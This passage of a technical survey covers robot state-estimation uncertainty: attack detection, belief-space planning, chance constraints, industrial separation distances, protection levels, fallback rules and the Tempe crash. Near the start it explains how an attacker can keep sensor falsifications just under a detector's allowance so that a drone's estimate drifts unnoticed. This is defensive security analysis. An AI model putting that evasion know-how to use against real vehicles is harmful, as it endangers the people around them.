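Here $r$ is the difference between measurement and prediction, and $b$ is an allowance for ordinary error. The test raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds a threshold. In the corridor, differences average about 0.84 m without an attack, so $b$ might be 1 m. An attacker who kept every difference at 1 m would never raise $S$ and would move the estimate by 9.5 cm per reading. The test therefore limits the speed of the drift but doesn't prevent it. A more accurate model allows a smaller $b$, which lowers that limit.

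SAVIOR detected nearly all simple attacks on a drone with a false-alarm rate below 2%, while an earlier detector with a linear model needed a rate of about 40% to do the same. Quinonez and colleagues then falsified the drone's altitude readings for 20 seconds in ways designed to evade each detector. The drone crashed with the earlier detector, but with SAVIOR it lost height slowly and recovered when the attack ended. Simulated wind gusts set off false alarms until the researchers added a wind sensor to the model. They exclude attackers who control every sensor and actuator, because at least one combination of sensors and actuators must stay reliable enough to reveal the conflict.

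A drone can still crash after an attack is detected. In *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020) report a recovery method that prevented crashes under attacks on multiple sensors. They tested it on six vehicle systems, including a real quadrotor and a rover.

Authentication can protect any number of connections if the devices at both ends and their secret keys are secure. It would block the kind of message tampering that ud din and colleagues rely on, much as authenticating satellite messages makes them harder to forge. But it doesn't protect against attacks on the sensors themselves, such as sound waves that disturb a gyroscope or lasers that dazzle a camera.

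An independent monitor needs at least one trustworthy source of data that the attacker has not reached through the planner. A second world model that receives the same camera images does not provide one. For the glass door, the monitor could be an ultrasonic sensor wired to a simple rule that stops the robot within braking distance of any obstacle. Ultrasonic sensors can also be attacked, but the attacker would have to manipulate both the camera and the ultrasonic sensor at once. The monitor also has to check for the right danger. Shen and colleagues point out that advanced self-driving systems use perception only to detect obstacles and rely on localisation to detect when the car is leaving its lane. A false position can therefore take the car off the road even when obstacle detection works perfectly.

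## How can a planner take uncertainty into account?

A planner can take uncertainty into account by choosing some actions for what the robot will learn from them, keeping the probability of a collision below a limit, or looking for a plan that works in every state the robot is likely to be in. All of these methods assume that the estimator's probabilities are correct. If the true position error is twice the stated one, a safety margin designed to allow one collision in a thousand can allow about sixty in a thousand.

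### Planning over beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model in which the planner chooses actions from the whole belief instead of a single estimated state. Let $V(b)$ be the lowest expected cost the robot can achieve from belief $b$ onwards. Then

$$V(b) = \min_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)\,c(s,a) + \sum_o P(o\mid a,b)\,V(b_{a,o})\Big]$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the cost of action $a$ in state $s$, and $b_{a,o}$ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after the action and the observation $o$. The first sum is the immediate cost, and the second is the expected cost of everything that follows. Looking at a door does not move the robot any closer to its goal, but it can lower the second sum by more than it adds to the first.

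In the earlier door example, the robot gives a probability of 0.5 to the door being open, and its detector outputs "open" for 90% of open doors and 20% of closed ones. Suppose that driving to the door and finding it closed wastes 20 s, that a detour takes 12 s longer than the open door, and that a look takes 2 s. Driving straight to the door then wastes 10 s on average. If the robot looks first, it gets the output "open" 55% of the time, after which driving to the door wastes only 3.6 s on average. The rest of the time it gets "closed", and the detour is better. The total is

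$$2 + 0.55 \times 3.6 + 0.45 \times 12 = 9.4 \text{ s}$$

so looking first is slightly better. If the initial probability is 0.9, driving straight to the door wastes only 2 s on average. A "closed" output would lower the probability to 0.53, and at that probability the door is still a better choice than the detour. The look cannot change what the robot does, so it only wastes time.

Exact planning of this kind quickly becomes too slow. With 10 possible actions and 10 possible observations at each step, there are 10 billion possible sequences over five steps. *Robust Belief Roadmap* (Bopardikar, Englot and Speranzon, 2013) calls the problem intractable over most state spaces relevant to robotics, which is why most planners simplify it.

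### The belief roadmap

One such simplification is the belief roadmap of Prentice and Roy, which Bopardikar and colleagues extend. The planner picks random collision-free points on the map and connects them into a network of possible routes. It then uses an extended Kalman filter to predict how the robot's covariance would change along each connection, and chooses the route with the smallest uncertainty at the goal. It can make these predictions before the robot moves because the covariance update does not use the measured values.

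Running the filter separately along every route would take a long time. Prentice and Roy avoid this by writing the covariance as $P = BC^{-1}$, because $B$ and $C$ then change linearly. For a single quantity with a movement variance $Q$ and a measurement variance $R$, one step is

$$\begin{pmatrix}B'\\ C'\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & Q\\ 1/R & 1+Q/R\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}B\\ C\end{pmatrix}$$

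In the first corridor example, the variance was 3.5 m² before the move, so $B = 3.5$ and $C = 1$. With $Q = 0.5$ and $R = 1$, the step gives $B' = 4$ and $C' = 5$, and their ratio is 0.8 m², as before. Multiplying the matrices of all the steps along a connection gives one matrix for the whole connection. The planner can then use this matrix to compute the final covariance from any starting covariance in a single operation.

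Bopardikar and colleagues also account for the possibility that a sensor returns no measurement, for example when a laser scanner points at a window. Suppose the corridor robot gets a reading only half the time. Its variance after the move is 0.8 m² with a reading and 4 m² without one, so the average is 2.4 m². Averaging $B$ and $C$ first would be faster, but it gives about 1.3 m², which far understates the uncertainty. Bopardikar and colleagues instead derive an upper bound on the expected variance in the direction where the robot is least certain, and choose the route with the smallest bound at the goal.

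They tested the method only computationally. It assumes that the robot stays close to its planned path and that the planner knows the probability of a missing measurement at every location, which they admit is hard to know precisely. It also assumes that missing measurements are independent over time. A robot beside a glass wall can lose many readings in a row, so this assumption is reasonable only if the map marks the glass.

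### Chance constraints

A chance constraint is an upper limit $\delta$ on the probability of a collision, and the planner looks for the cheapest plan that stays within it. For a flat wall and a Gaussian position error with covariance $P$, the limit becomes a minimum distance:

$$\text{margin} \ge z_{1-\delta}\,\sqrt{n^\top P\,n}$$

Here $n$ is a unit vector pointing at the wall, so the square root is the standard deviation in that direction. A Gaussian error exceeds $z_{1-\delta}$ standard deviations with probability $\delta$.

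For a risk limit of 0.1%, $z$ is 3.09. If the estimated standard deviation is 0.2 m, the planner must keep the robot's edge at least 0.62 m from the wall. If the true standard deviation is 0.4 m, this margin is 1.55 standard deviations and the risk is about 6%. The correct margin would be 1.24 m.

When a planner decides how far a robot must stay from a wall, only the uncertainty toward that wall matters. A robot in a corridor might have a standard deviation of 0.4 m along the corridor and 0.1 m across it. It then needs 1.24 m of clearance from the end wall but only 0.31 m from the side walls. A planner given a single overall figure could not set these clearances separately, and might find no route down a narrow corridor.

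The factor of 3.09 also depends on the error being Gaussian. Suppose that 1% of position estimates come from a wrong match and have a standard deviation of 2 m, and the rest have the stated 0.2 m. A margin of 0.62 m then leaves a risk of about 0.5%, five times the limit. If only the mean error of zero and the standard deviation of 0.2 m were known, the planner would need a margin of 6.3 m to keep the risk within 0.1% for every possible error distribution.

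Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Motion Planning in the Presence of Estimation Uncertainty*, add a further margin for errors in the state estimate. They show in theory and in simulation that a planner with a small margin has to replan often to keep the robot safe, and that a larger margin reduces the need to replan but makes the robot move more cautiously.

### From one step to a whole route

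A limit on each step does not directly limit the risk of the whole drive. Zhong, Golestaneh and Chamzas (2026), in *Terminal Matters*, for example, require the robot to be free of collisions with at least a chosen probability at every moment. The probability of at least one collision on the route can be much higher than the probability at any single moment, but it is never more than the sum:

$$P(\text{any collision}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{N} P(\text{collision at step } t)$$

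For 100 steps with a risk of 0.1% each, the bound is 10%. If the errors at different steps are independent, the total risk is 9.5%, and if the robot has the same error throughout, it is 0.1%. A filter's position error usually changes slowly, so the true risk is often well below the bound. The bound also depends on how finely the planner divides the route. If the same route were divided into 1,000 shorter steps at 0.1% each, the bound would be 100%.

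To keep the total risk over a route of 100 steps below 0.1%, the planner can limit each step to 0.001%, which raises the margin from 0.62 m to 0.85 m. If only ten of the steps pass near a wall and the others carry practically no risk, the planner can allow 0.01% for each of the ten, and a margin of 0.74 m is enough. These increases are small because the tails of a Gaussian distribution fall off quickly. For the same reason, the result is very sensitive to the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is really 0.4 m, the 0.85 m margin leaves a risk of about 1.6% per step, roughly 1,600 times the limit.

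A planner can sometimes keep uncertainty from growing by having the robot move less at each step, as OCULAR's robot did when it slowed down in uncertain regions. If no plan meets the limit, the robot needs a fallback.

### Separation distances in industry

Robot arms that work near people already use margins for position uncertainty. In speed and separation monitoring, the arm has to come to a stop before a person could collide with it. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 sets the minimum distance, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives as

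$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The first three terms are the distance the person moves before the arm has stopped, the distance the arm moves before it starts to brake, and its braking distance. $C$ is an allowance for a person's reach, $Z_d$ is the uncertainty in the person's position, and $Z_r$ is the uncertainty in the arm's position. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* replaces the first three terms with speeds and times. If the arm brakes steadily, its average speed while braking is half its initial speed $v_r$, so for a person approaching at speed $v_h$

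$$S_p = (v_r+v_h)\,t_{\text{react}} + \Big(\frac{v_r}{2}+v_h\Big)t_{\text{stop}} + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Suppose the arm moves at 1.0 m/s and the person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react and the arm takes another 0.3 s to stop. (These numbers, and the allowances for reach and the person's position below, are illustrative.)

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
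| Movement before braking | (1.0 + 1.6) × 0.1 | 0.26 m |
| Movement during braking | (0.5 + 1.6) × 0.3 | 0.63 m |
| Person's reach | – | 0.20 m |
| Uncertainty in the person's position | – | 0.05 m |
| Uncertainty in the arm's position | – | 0.0001 m |
| Minimum distance | – | 1.14 m |

The LiDAR paper gives the last uncertainty, 0.1 mm, as typical for a robot arm. If the system located people less accurately and $Z_d$ were 0.30 m, the minimum distance would be 1.39 m. Delay can matter more. If the image of the person were 0.4 s older than the system assumed, the distance would have to increase by 1.04 m.

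The formula adds the uncertainties as fixed distances and has no term for how often the real errors may exceed them. If the error in the person's position is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, an engineer who enters 0.1 m for $Z_d$ covers 84% of errors towards the arm, while 0.31 m covers 99.9%. Choosing $Z_d$ is harder with a learned estimator. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses deep learning to locate people and adapts the arm's speed to their positions. In such a system, $Z_d$ would have to cover the network's errors in the factory where the arm works, not only in its test data.

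The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that the 2025 revision of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 moved the content of ISO/TS 15066 into Part 2. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* also describes the revision as combining the two documents, but ISO (2025) still lists ISO/TS 15066 as a complement to the new standard.

### A wider margin or another look

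A robot that is unsure of its position can keep further from the walls in an open hall with almost no delay, but it may not have room to do so in a doorway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot 0.6 m wide has to pass through a doorway 1.2 m wide, leaving 0.3 m on each side. If the total risk of collision is limited to 0.1%, each side is allowed 0.05%, which requires a clearance of 3.29 standard deviations of the position error. With a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the robot would need 0.66 m on each side, so the planner would have to choose a wider route that takes 40 s longer.

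A marker on the wall lets the robot measure its position with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Combining this with the existing estimate gives

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/0.2^2 + 1/0.1^2}} = 0.089 \text{ m}$$

and the required margin falls to 0.29 m, so the robot fits. If the look takes 5 s and the robot can read the marker with probability $p$, looking first costs $5 + (1-p) \times 40$ seconds on average, because the robot still has to take the long route when the reading fails. At $p = 0.7$ this is 17 s. Looking is better than going straight to the long route whenever $p$ is above 12.5%.

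The robot also has to look at the right time. If every move adds 0.01 m² of variance, one move raises the standard deviation from 0.089 to 0.134 m and the margin to 0.44 m, so the robot no longer fits. A planner that works out the covariance along the route, as the belief roadmap does, can find this problem in advance and schedule the look just before the doorway, which a planner that only triggers a look whenever uncertainty is high cannot do.

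The calculation assumes that the marker supplies independent information. If the marker is 0.3 m from its mapped position, the robot's reported uncertainty will still fall, but the robot may hit the door frame. A wider margin would give some protection against such an error.

### One plan for every likely state

Margins suit quantities such as distance, but many plans depend on yes-or-no facts. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026) gives the example of a robot that puts away groceries using a vision-language model (VLM), which answers questions about images. The VLM's output gives a 60% probability that the top shelf is clear and a 95% probability that the bottom shelf is. A robot that accepts "yes" for both shelves may put the milk on the top shelf and knock over a hidden jar. Putting the milk on the bottom shelf works whether or not the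 top shelf is clear.

Their method, Probability-Ranked Valid State Search (PRaVaSS), finds such plans by collecting the most probable states and passing them to a planner. It first sends the camera image and one question for each fact to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The model assigns a probability to every word it might output next, and PRaVaSS divides the probability of "Yes" by the total for "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" had a probability of 0.45 and "No" 0.30, the fact would have a probability of 60%. PRaVaSS then recalibrates these values with Platt scaling, which resembles the temperature scaling described earlier but can also shift all the scores by a constant.

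Next, it multiplies the probabilities of the individual facts to get the probability of each complete state, as if the facts were independent, and removes the states that violate the task's constraints. Fast Downward, a planning program, derives most of these constraints, such as the rule that an object cannot be in two places at once, from a formal description of the task. Azran and Keren work through an example with three facts, which have probabilities of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, where exactly one of the first two must be true. This table uses their numbers with invented facts.

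| Milk is on the counter | Milk is in the fridge | Shelf is clear | Product | After removing impossible states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.378 | 70% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.108 | 20% |
| No | Yes | No | 0.042 | 8% |
| Yes | No | No | 0.012 | 2% |

The other four states, in which the milk is in both places or in neither, had 46% of the probability before the constraint removed them. If the engineer asks for a set with at least 80% of the probability, PRaVaSS returns the first two states, which together have 90%. The planner must then find a single plan that reaches the goal from either one.

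With 30 facts there are about a billion states, too many to list. PRaVaSS starts with the most likely value of every fact and changes one fact at a time. Changing a fact with probability $p$ from its likely to its unlikely value multiplies the probability of the state by $(1-p)/p$, which is never more than 1. The search can therefore collect states from most to least probable and stop when their total probability reaches a chosen level. For a total of 99%, the median search visited 159 states. Beyond 24 facts, listing every state took longer than the ten-second limit. In theory, the search can still take exponential time if it meets very many impossible states.

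### How well the plans worked

Azran and Keren tested the plans on 1,200 rendered scenes of stacked blocks and 600 scenes of groceries on tables, without a physical robot. They searched for the largest set of states for which the planner could find a plan, instead of fixing the total probability in advance. They compared this with planning from the single best guess and with a method that treats every doubtful fact as possibly true or false.

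| Planning from | Blocksworld | Groceries World |
|---|---|---|
| Single best guess | 16.7% | 70.7% |
| Both values of every doubtful fact | 16.8% | 73.3% |
| Set of states, weaker constraints | 16.2% | 73.2% |
| Set of states, full constraints | 32.6% | 80.0% |

The gain in Blocksworld disappeared without the full constraints. The constraints were not enough on their own, because the other two methods did no better when given the same constraints in a later run. In that run, Azran and Keren also tried five other VLMs. In Blocksworld, the set of states gave better plans than the best guess for every model. For the largest Gemma 4 model, the success rate rose from 35.0% to 84.1%. In Groceries World, two of the smaller Gemma models gave such vague probabilities that every method using them succeeded only about 10% of the time.

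The reported 16.7% success rate for planning from the single best guess in Blocksworld is much lower than the paper's other results imply. In its test of state estimation, GPT-4.1's best guess was the true state in 79% of Blocksworld scenes. Planning from the true state succeeded in every scene, so planning from the best guess should have succeeded in at least about 79%. The paper does not explain the difference. Until someone does, the near-doubling in Blocksworld is weaker evidence than the smaller gain in Groceries World.

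The stated probability of a set also differs from its coverage, which is how often such sets contain the true state. With GPT-4.1, the gap was up to 11 percentage points for sets with a requested probability between 90% and 99%. It was slightly larger in the main run for Groceries World at 90%, where the sets had a stated probability of 91% but contained the true state 78% of the time. Requesting 99% there raised coverage to 96%, but the average set grew from 27 states to 248, which makes it harder to find a plan that works for every state in the set.

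Some of this gap may come from the assumption that facts are independent, since glare on the camera could cause several errors at once. Azran and Keren simulated a disturbance that affected a group of facts together. The stated probability of the sets was never more than 4.4 percentage points too high, mainly because the sets became up to 4.6 times larger than necessary. This is reassuring, but the simulation had only one disturbance, and the probability of every individual fact was correct by design.

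Choosing states by probability also ignores what happens if the plan fails. A state with a 5% chance of being true, in which the robot would break a glass jar, is treated the same as an equally likely state in which it would waste a minute. A POMDP would take into account how bad each outcome is.

A separate simulation of 115 household tasks with hidden objects tested how much one extra observation helps. Before the observation, planning from the best guess succeeded in 72.2% of tasks and planning from a set of states in 93.0%. An error-free observation of one hidden fact raised these rates to 80.0% and 96.5%. Planning for several possibilities without the observation therefore succeeded more often than planning from a single guess with it. The observed fact was chosen at random, so the results don't show how much a planner could gain by choosing where to look.

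### Cupboards and pushed objects

A planner can also choose the plan that works in the largest share of likely states, without requiring it to work in all of them. Gupta, Zhang and Gupta, in *Estimating Perceptual Uncertainty to Predict Robust Motion Plans*, do this for a robot that opens drawers and cupboards. One part of their network estimates the position of the handle and the orientation of the surface from a colour image with depth. Another part, which they train on errors the network makes on images it has not seen, predicts the standard deviations. The planner draws 20 possible handles and surfaces from the resulting distribution and chooses the candidate plan $\pi_k$ that works for the most of them:

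$$\pi_{\text{robust}} = \arg\max_k \sum_{y} \rho(\pi_k, y)$$

where $\rho$ is 1 if the plan works for the sampled handle and surface $y$ and 0 otherwise.

The success rate rose only slightly for cupboards with hinged doors, from 34.9% to 35.8%, and stayed at 80.4% for drawers. Giving every drawer the same uncertainty lowered the rate for drawers to 79.1%. The planner worked best on the validation data when Gupta and colleagues shrank the predicted standard deviations to 40% of their size for drawers and 20% for hinged doors, so the uncertainty that best described the errors was not the most useful for planning. They checked the plans by computation, using the true position of each handle, so the results do not include errors that a real arm would make.

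Zhong and colleagues did test a physical robot, which pushed objects across a flat surface. Their planner, KiTe, adds a cost for uncertainty at the end of the plan, so it may choose a longer push against a more stable side of the object. The cost is the Wasserstein distance between the final belief and the goal, a measure of how far probability would have to move to turn one into the other. For a Gaussian belief with mean $\mu$ and covariance $P$ and a goal at a single point $g$, its square is

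$$W^2 = \lVert \mu-g \rVert^2 + \text{tr}(P)$$

which is the average squared distance of the object from the goal. By Markov's inequality, the object ends up within a distance $r$ of the goal with a probability of at least $1 - W^2/r^2$. Suppose both pushes end at the goal on average, the short one with a standard deviation of 2 cm in each direction and the long one with 1 cm. For a goal radius of 5 cm, the guaranteed success rates are 68% and 92%. The true Gaussian rates would be about 96% and almost 100%, so the bound is loose, but it ranks the pushes correctly.

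KiTe learns from recorded pushes both how the object moves and how much its movement varies. Zhong and colleagues report that it reached the goal more reliably than planners without the final cost, both in simulation and on the physical robot. KiTe does not plan for measurements along the way, so it can reduce the final uncertainty only by choosing more predictable pushes.

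## When should uncertainty make the robot slow down, fall back or stop?

A planner can widen its margins or take another look only while an acceptable plan remains. When none does, the robot needs a rule for whether it may continue. Aviation has had such a rule for decades. An aircraft may use satellite navigation for an approach only while a computed bound on its position error stays below the largest error the approach can tolerate.

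### Protection levels and alert limits

Engineers call the computed bound the protection level and the largest tolerable error the alert limit. The protection level changes with the quality of the measurements, whereas the alert limit depends on the manoeuvre. Integrity risk is the probability that the true error exceeds the protection level without a warning. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) explains that the target for this risk comes from an analysis of the harm an undetected error could cause. Time to alert is the longest permitted delay between an error becoming too large and the warning. For a satellite-guided aircraft approach, it is about six seconds. The delivery robot would travel 9 m in that time at 1.5 m/s, so it needs a much faster warning.

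In *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019) derive alert limits for cars from US road standards. A freeway lane is 3.6 m wide and a large passenger car is 2.1 m wide, which leaves 0.75 m on each side. Bends reduce this to 0.72 m. The authors set some of that aside for errors in the car's heading, giving a sideways limit of 0.57 m. The table compares this with the limits they list for other kinds of transport.

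| Operation | Alert limit | Accepted probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite-guided approach, down to 61 m above the runway | 35 m (vertical) | 1 in 10 million per approach |
| Full instrument landing | 5 m (vertical) | 1 in a billion per landing |
| Telling which of two parallel tracks a train is on | 2.5 m | 1 in a billion per hour |
| Car on a freeway | 0.57 m (sideways) | 1 in 100 million per hour |
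| Car on a local street | 0.29 m (sideways) | 1 in 100 million per hour |

For the last column, Reid and colleagues aimed to make road travel about a hundred times safer, roughly as safe per mile as commercial flying. They assumed that one failure in a hundred causes a fatal crash, then divided the permitted failures among the car's systems.

If the errors were Gaussian, a bound with this integrity risk would be 5.73 standard deviations from the estimate. The robot at the doorway in the previous section had 0.3 m to spare on each side and a standard deviation of 0.089 m, which just met a collision risk limit of 0.1%. At the integrity risk for cars, its protection level would be 0.51 m, so the rule would keep it out. The factor of 5.73 is an extrapolation, because engineers rarely have enough data to know how often errors that large occur.

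In *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry With On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested covariance-based protection levels on mobile robots. They scaled the covariances from four existing systems so that the resulting regions should have contained the true position 99.73% of the time. On ten recordings from a wheeled robot, the regions contained it between 0% and 85% of the time on average, depending on the system and the assumed sensor noise. The system that reached 85% had an average position error of over 5 m.

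Their own system assumes a hard limit on each sensor error instead of a probability distribution. In one dimension, suppose the robot's predicted distance to a wall is 10.0 m with an error of at most 3.0 m, and its rangefinder returns 12.0 m with an error of at most 1.5 m. The distance must lie between 7.0 and 13.0 m and between 10.5 and 13.5 m, so it lies between 10.5 and 13.0 m. A reading of 18.0 m would give a range of 16.5 to 19.5 m, which does not overlap with the predicted range, so at least one of the assumed limits would have to be wrong.

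These bounds contained the true position throughout every recording with continuous ground truth. The guarantee holds only while the real sensor errors stay within the assumed limits, which Zhu and colleagues set generously. The bounds are also wide, averaging 1.8 m (about 0.9 m either way) in an indoor test where position errors were typically about 0.3 m. This was roughly half the width of the best competing bounds with full coverage, but it is still too wide for a car in its lane or a robot in a doorway, so a gate that used these bounds would be safe but would hardly ever let the robot proceed.

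### A threshold from costs

Alert limits suit tasks in which a known position error leads to an accident. For other tasks, engineers can derive a threshold from costs. Let $p$ be the probability of failure if the robot continues, $H$ the harm from a failure, and $C$ the cost of falling back. Continuing has the lower expected cost if

$$pH < C, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{C}{H}$$

If a failure would do 10,000 units of harm and falling back would do 10, the threshold for falling back is a failure probability of 0.001. If the estimator reports a probability of 0.0005, the expected harm of continuing is 5 and the robot continues. But if the true probability is 0.01, the expected harm is 100, ten times that of falling back. Over 1,000 such decisions, the engineer would expect an average of 0.5 failures but get about ten.

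A wrong probability matters here only when it puts the robot on the wrong side of the threshold. A report of 0.00005 when the truth is 0.0005 is also wrong by a factor of ten, but the robot should continue in both cases. Wrongly continuing can also be much worse than wrongly falling back. At a true probability of 0.01, continuing has an expected loss 90 higher than falling back, whereas at 0.0005, falling back has an expected loss only 5 higher than continuing.

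An engineer who doubts the estimator can include that doubt in the calculation. Suppose there is a chance $d$ that conditions have changed and the true probability is 0.01 instead of 0.0005. The average probability is then $0.0005 + 0.0095d$, which reaches the threshold when $d$ is about 5%. Even a small chance that the estimator's confidence is wrong can therefore justify a fallback when the possible harm is large.

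The formula assumes that falling back removes all the risk. If the fallback fails with probability $q$, it is worthwhile only if $(p-q)H > C$. A robot already sliding on ice, for example, may have a high probability of failure whether or not it brakes. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the key question for software agents built on language models is likewise whether an intervention would change the outcome, which cannot be determined from the probability of failure alone.

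### Responses short of stopping

An uncertain robot can respond in several ways before it has to stop. The table uses a harm of 10,000, and its other numbers are invented. Each total is the penalty for the response plus the expected harm that remains. The low-risk column divides the failure probabilities shown by ten, and the high-risk column multiplies them by ten.

| Response | Cost | Remaining failure probability | Total at low risk | Total at medium risk | Total at high risk |
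|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 0.20% | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Sense again | 1 | 0.12% | 2.2 | 13 | 121 |
| Change viewpoint | 3 | 0.05% | 3.5 | 8 | 53 |
| Slow down | 5 | 0.04% | 5.4 | 9 | 45 |
| Switch to a simpler controller | 8 | 0.02% | 8.2 | 10 | 28 |
| Reach a safe stopping state | 10 | 0.01% | 10.1 | 11 | 20 |

The robot should continue when risk is low, change its viewpoint when risk is medium and stop when risk is high. A gate that could only permit or block the action would also stop the robot at medium risk.

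The right response also depends on why the robot is uncertain. Repeating a measurement helps with random noise but not with glass, which calls for another angle or another kind of sensor. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance. With a delay of 0.3 s and braking at 1 m/s², the delivery robot needs about 1.6 m to stop from 1.5 m/s but only 0.3 m from 0.5 m/s, so it can choose a speed that lets it stop within the distance it is sure is clear. A simpler controller helps only if it does not rely on the doubtful estimate. For example, one that follows the corridor wall with an ultrasonic sensor could keep working after the camera-based position estimate becomes unreliable.

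A single uncertainty score can hide why a robot is uncertain. Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, separately estimate how ambiguous an instruction is, how unfamiliar the task is and how likely the plan is to succeed. They combine these into one number, which determines whether the robot proceeds, halts or asks for clarification. A planner could make better use of the separate estimates, for example by asking a question when the instruction is ambiguous and looking for a better plan when the instruction is clear but the plan is poor.

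### Enforcing the response

Engineers can enforce such rules with run-time assurance. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives the robot, and a small monitor checks its commands. If a command would take the robot into a state where a simple backup controller could no longer keep it safe, the monitor switches to the backup.

For the delivery robot, that point depends on how quickly it can stop:

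| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Braking from 1.5 m/s at 1 m/s² | 1.5² / 2 | 1.13 m |
| Movement before the brakes act | 1.5 × 0.3 | 0.45 m |
| Movement between two checks, at ten checks per second | 1.5 × 0.1 | 0.15 m |
| Protection level | – | 0.50 m |
| Distance at which the backup must take over | – | 2.23 m |

If the monitor waited until the estimated distance was 1.5 m, it would detect the danger correctly but too late. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires more generally that the total delay from detection to response be shorter than the time in which the hazard becomes unrecoverable. It also recommends that the local protection work independently of the task model, and that the robot keep enough power in reserve for sensing and braking.

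The gate needs separate thresholds for starting and ending a fallback. Suppose a robot slows down whenever its reported standard deviation exceeds 0.50 m, and that value fluctuates around 0.49 m with a spread of 0.02 m. If the fluctuations are independent and the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot will switch between fast and slow about four times a second. If the robot speeds up again only when the value falls below 0.40 m, it will slow down once and stay slow until its estimate has clearly improved.

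The exit threshold can also be too strict. The filter in the earlier example had a standard deviation of about 0.31 m in normal operation, so an exit threshold of 0.30 m would keep the robot in its fallback indefinitely. A robot stopped in front of a blank wall may also get no new information from its sensors, so its fallback has to include a safe way to gather some, such as turning on the spot.

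### When stopping is dangerous

Switching off the motors is safe for a wheeled robot on level ground but not for one that has to balance. Suppose a robot's mass is concentrated 0.9 m above the ground and the robot leans by 1° when its motors stop. If nothing resists the fall, it will lean by about 14° one second later. To stop safely, it has to keep its balance controller running, take a step or lower itself to the ground, and each of these requires a usable estimate of its tilt.

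A load can limit how hard the robot may brake. A crate whose centre of mass is 0.6 m above the platform and 0.15 m behind its front edge starts to tip at a deceleration of

$$9.81 \times \frac{0.15}{0.6} = 2.5 \text{ m/s}^2$$

An emergency stop at 3 m/s² could throw the crate off the platform. Braking at 2 m/s² would keep it on, but stopping from 1.5 m/s would take 0.56 m instead of 0.38 m, so the gate has to act earlier when the robot carries the crate.

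SparkLab's survey also covers robots that hold something hot or fragile and platforms that carry a person. Its alternatives to an immediate stop include making a controlled retreat, putting the object down safely and continuing with less force. Engineers have to choose and test these fallbacks for each task because, for example, a robot can safely put down a hot pan only if there is a suitable place for it.

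### The Tempe collision

In March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

| Time before impact | What the software did |
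|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Changed the classification several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | Classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path and recognised an emergency |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alarm and began to slow the car |

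Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore often treated her as stationary, although it had been detecting her for seconds as she crossed the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The one-second gap before the car began to slow was deliberate. Uber's developers had been concerned about false alarms causing unnecessary hard braking, so the software delayed its response for a second while it checked the hazard. After that, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it warned the operator and slowed the car gradually. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but she had been looking at her phone. The car's original automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving.

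A rough calculation shows the effect of waiting. At 1.2 s before impact, the car was about 23 m away and travelling at about 69 km/h. Immediate braking at 7 m/s², the software's limit, would have reduced the impact speed from about 63 km/h to about 25 km/h, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. At the first detection, the car was about 110 m away, and gentle braking at 1.8 m/s² from then on would have stopped it in time.

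At 5.6 s there was little evidence that a collision was coming, and a car that brakes for every doubtful object would be hard to use and could cause rear-end collisions. But the software could have treated the repeated changes of classification as a sign of uncertainty and slowed the car slightly, leaving more time for a later decision. The safety board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay.

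### Failure detectors for learned policies

When a learned policy outputs only actions, a gate has no position error to compare with an alert limit. Researchers have therefore built detectors that use other signals to predict whether the policy is about to fail. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIPER, a detector that combines two signals and needs no examples of failures.

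The first signal measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. A small network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on images from successful runs, and the copy tends to be poor on unfamiliar images. The second signal measures the policy's uncertainty about what to do next. FIPER samples many possible action sequences and computes their entropy, which is a better measure than variance when the policy has several good options. If a policy is equally likely to pass a chair exactly 1 m to the left or 1 m to the right, the variance of its sideways position is 1 m². If it is equally likely to go anywhere in between, including into the chair, the variance is only 0.33 m² but the entropy is higher. FIPER raises an alarm when both signals, each summed over a short window, exceed their thresholds.

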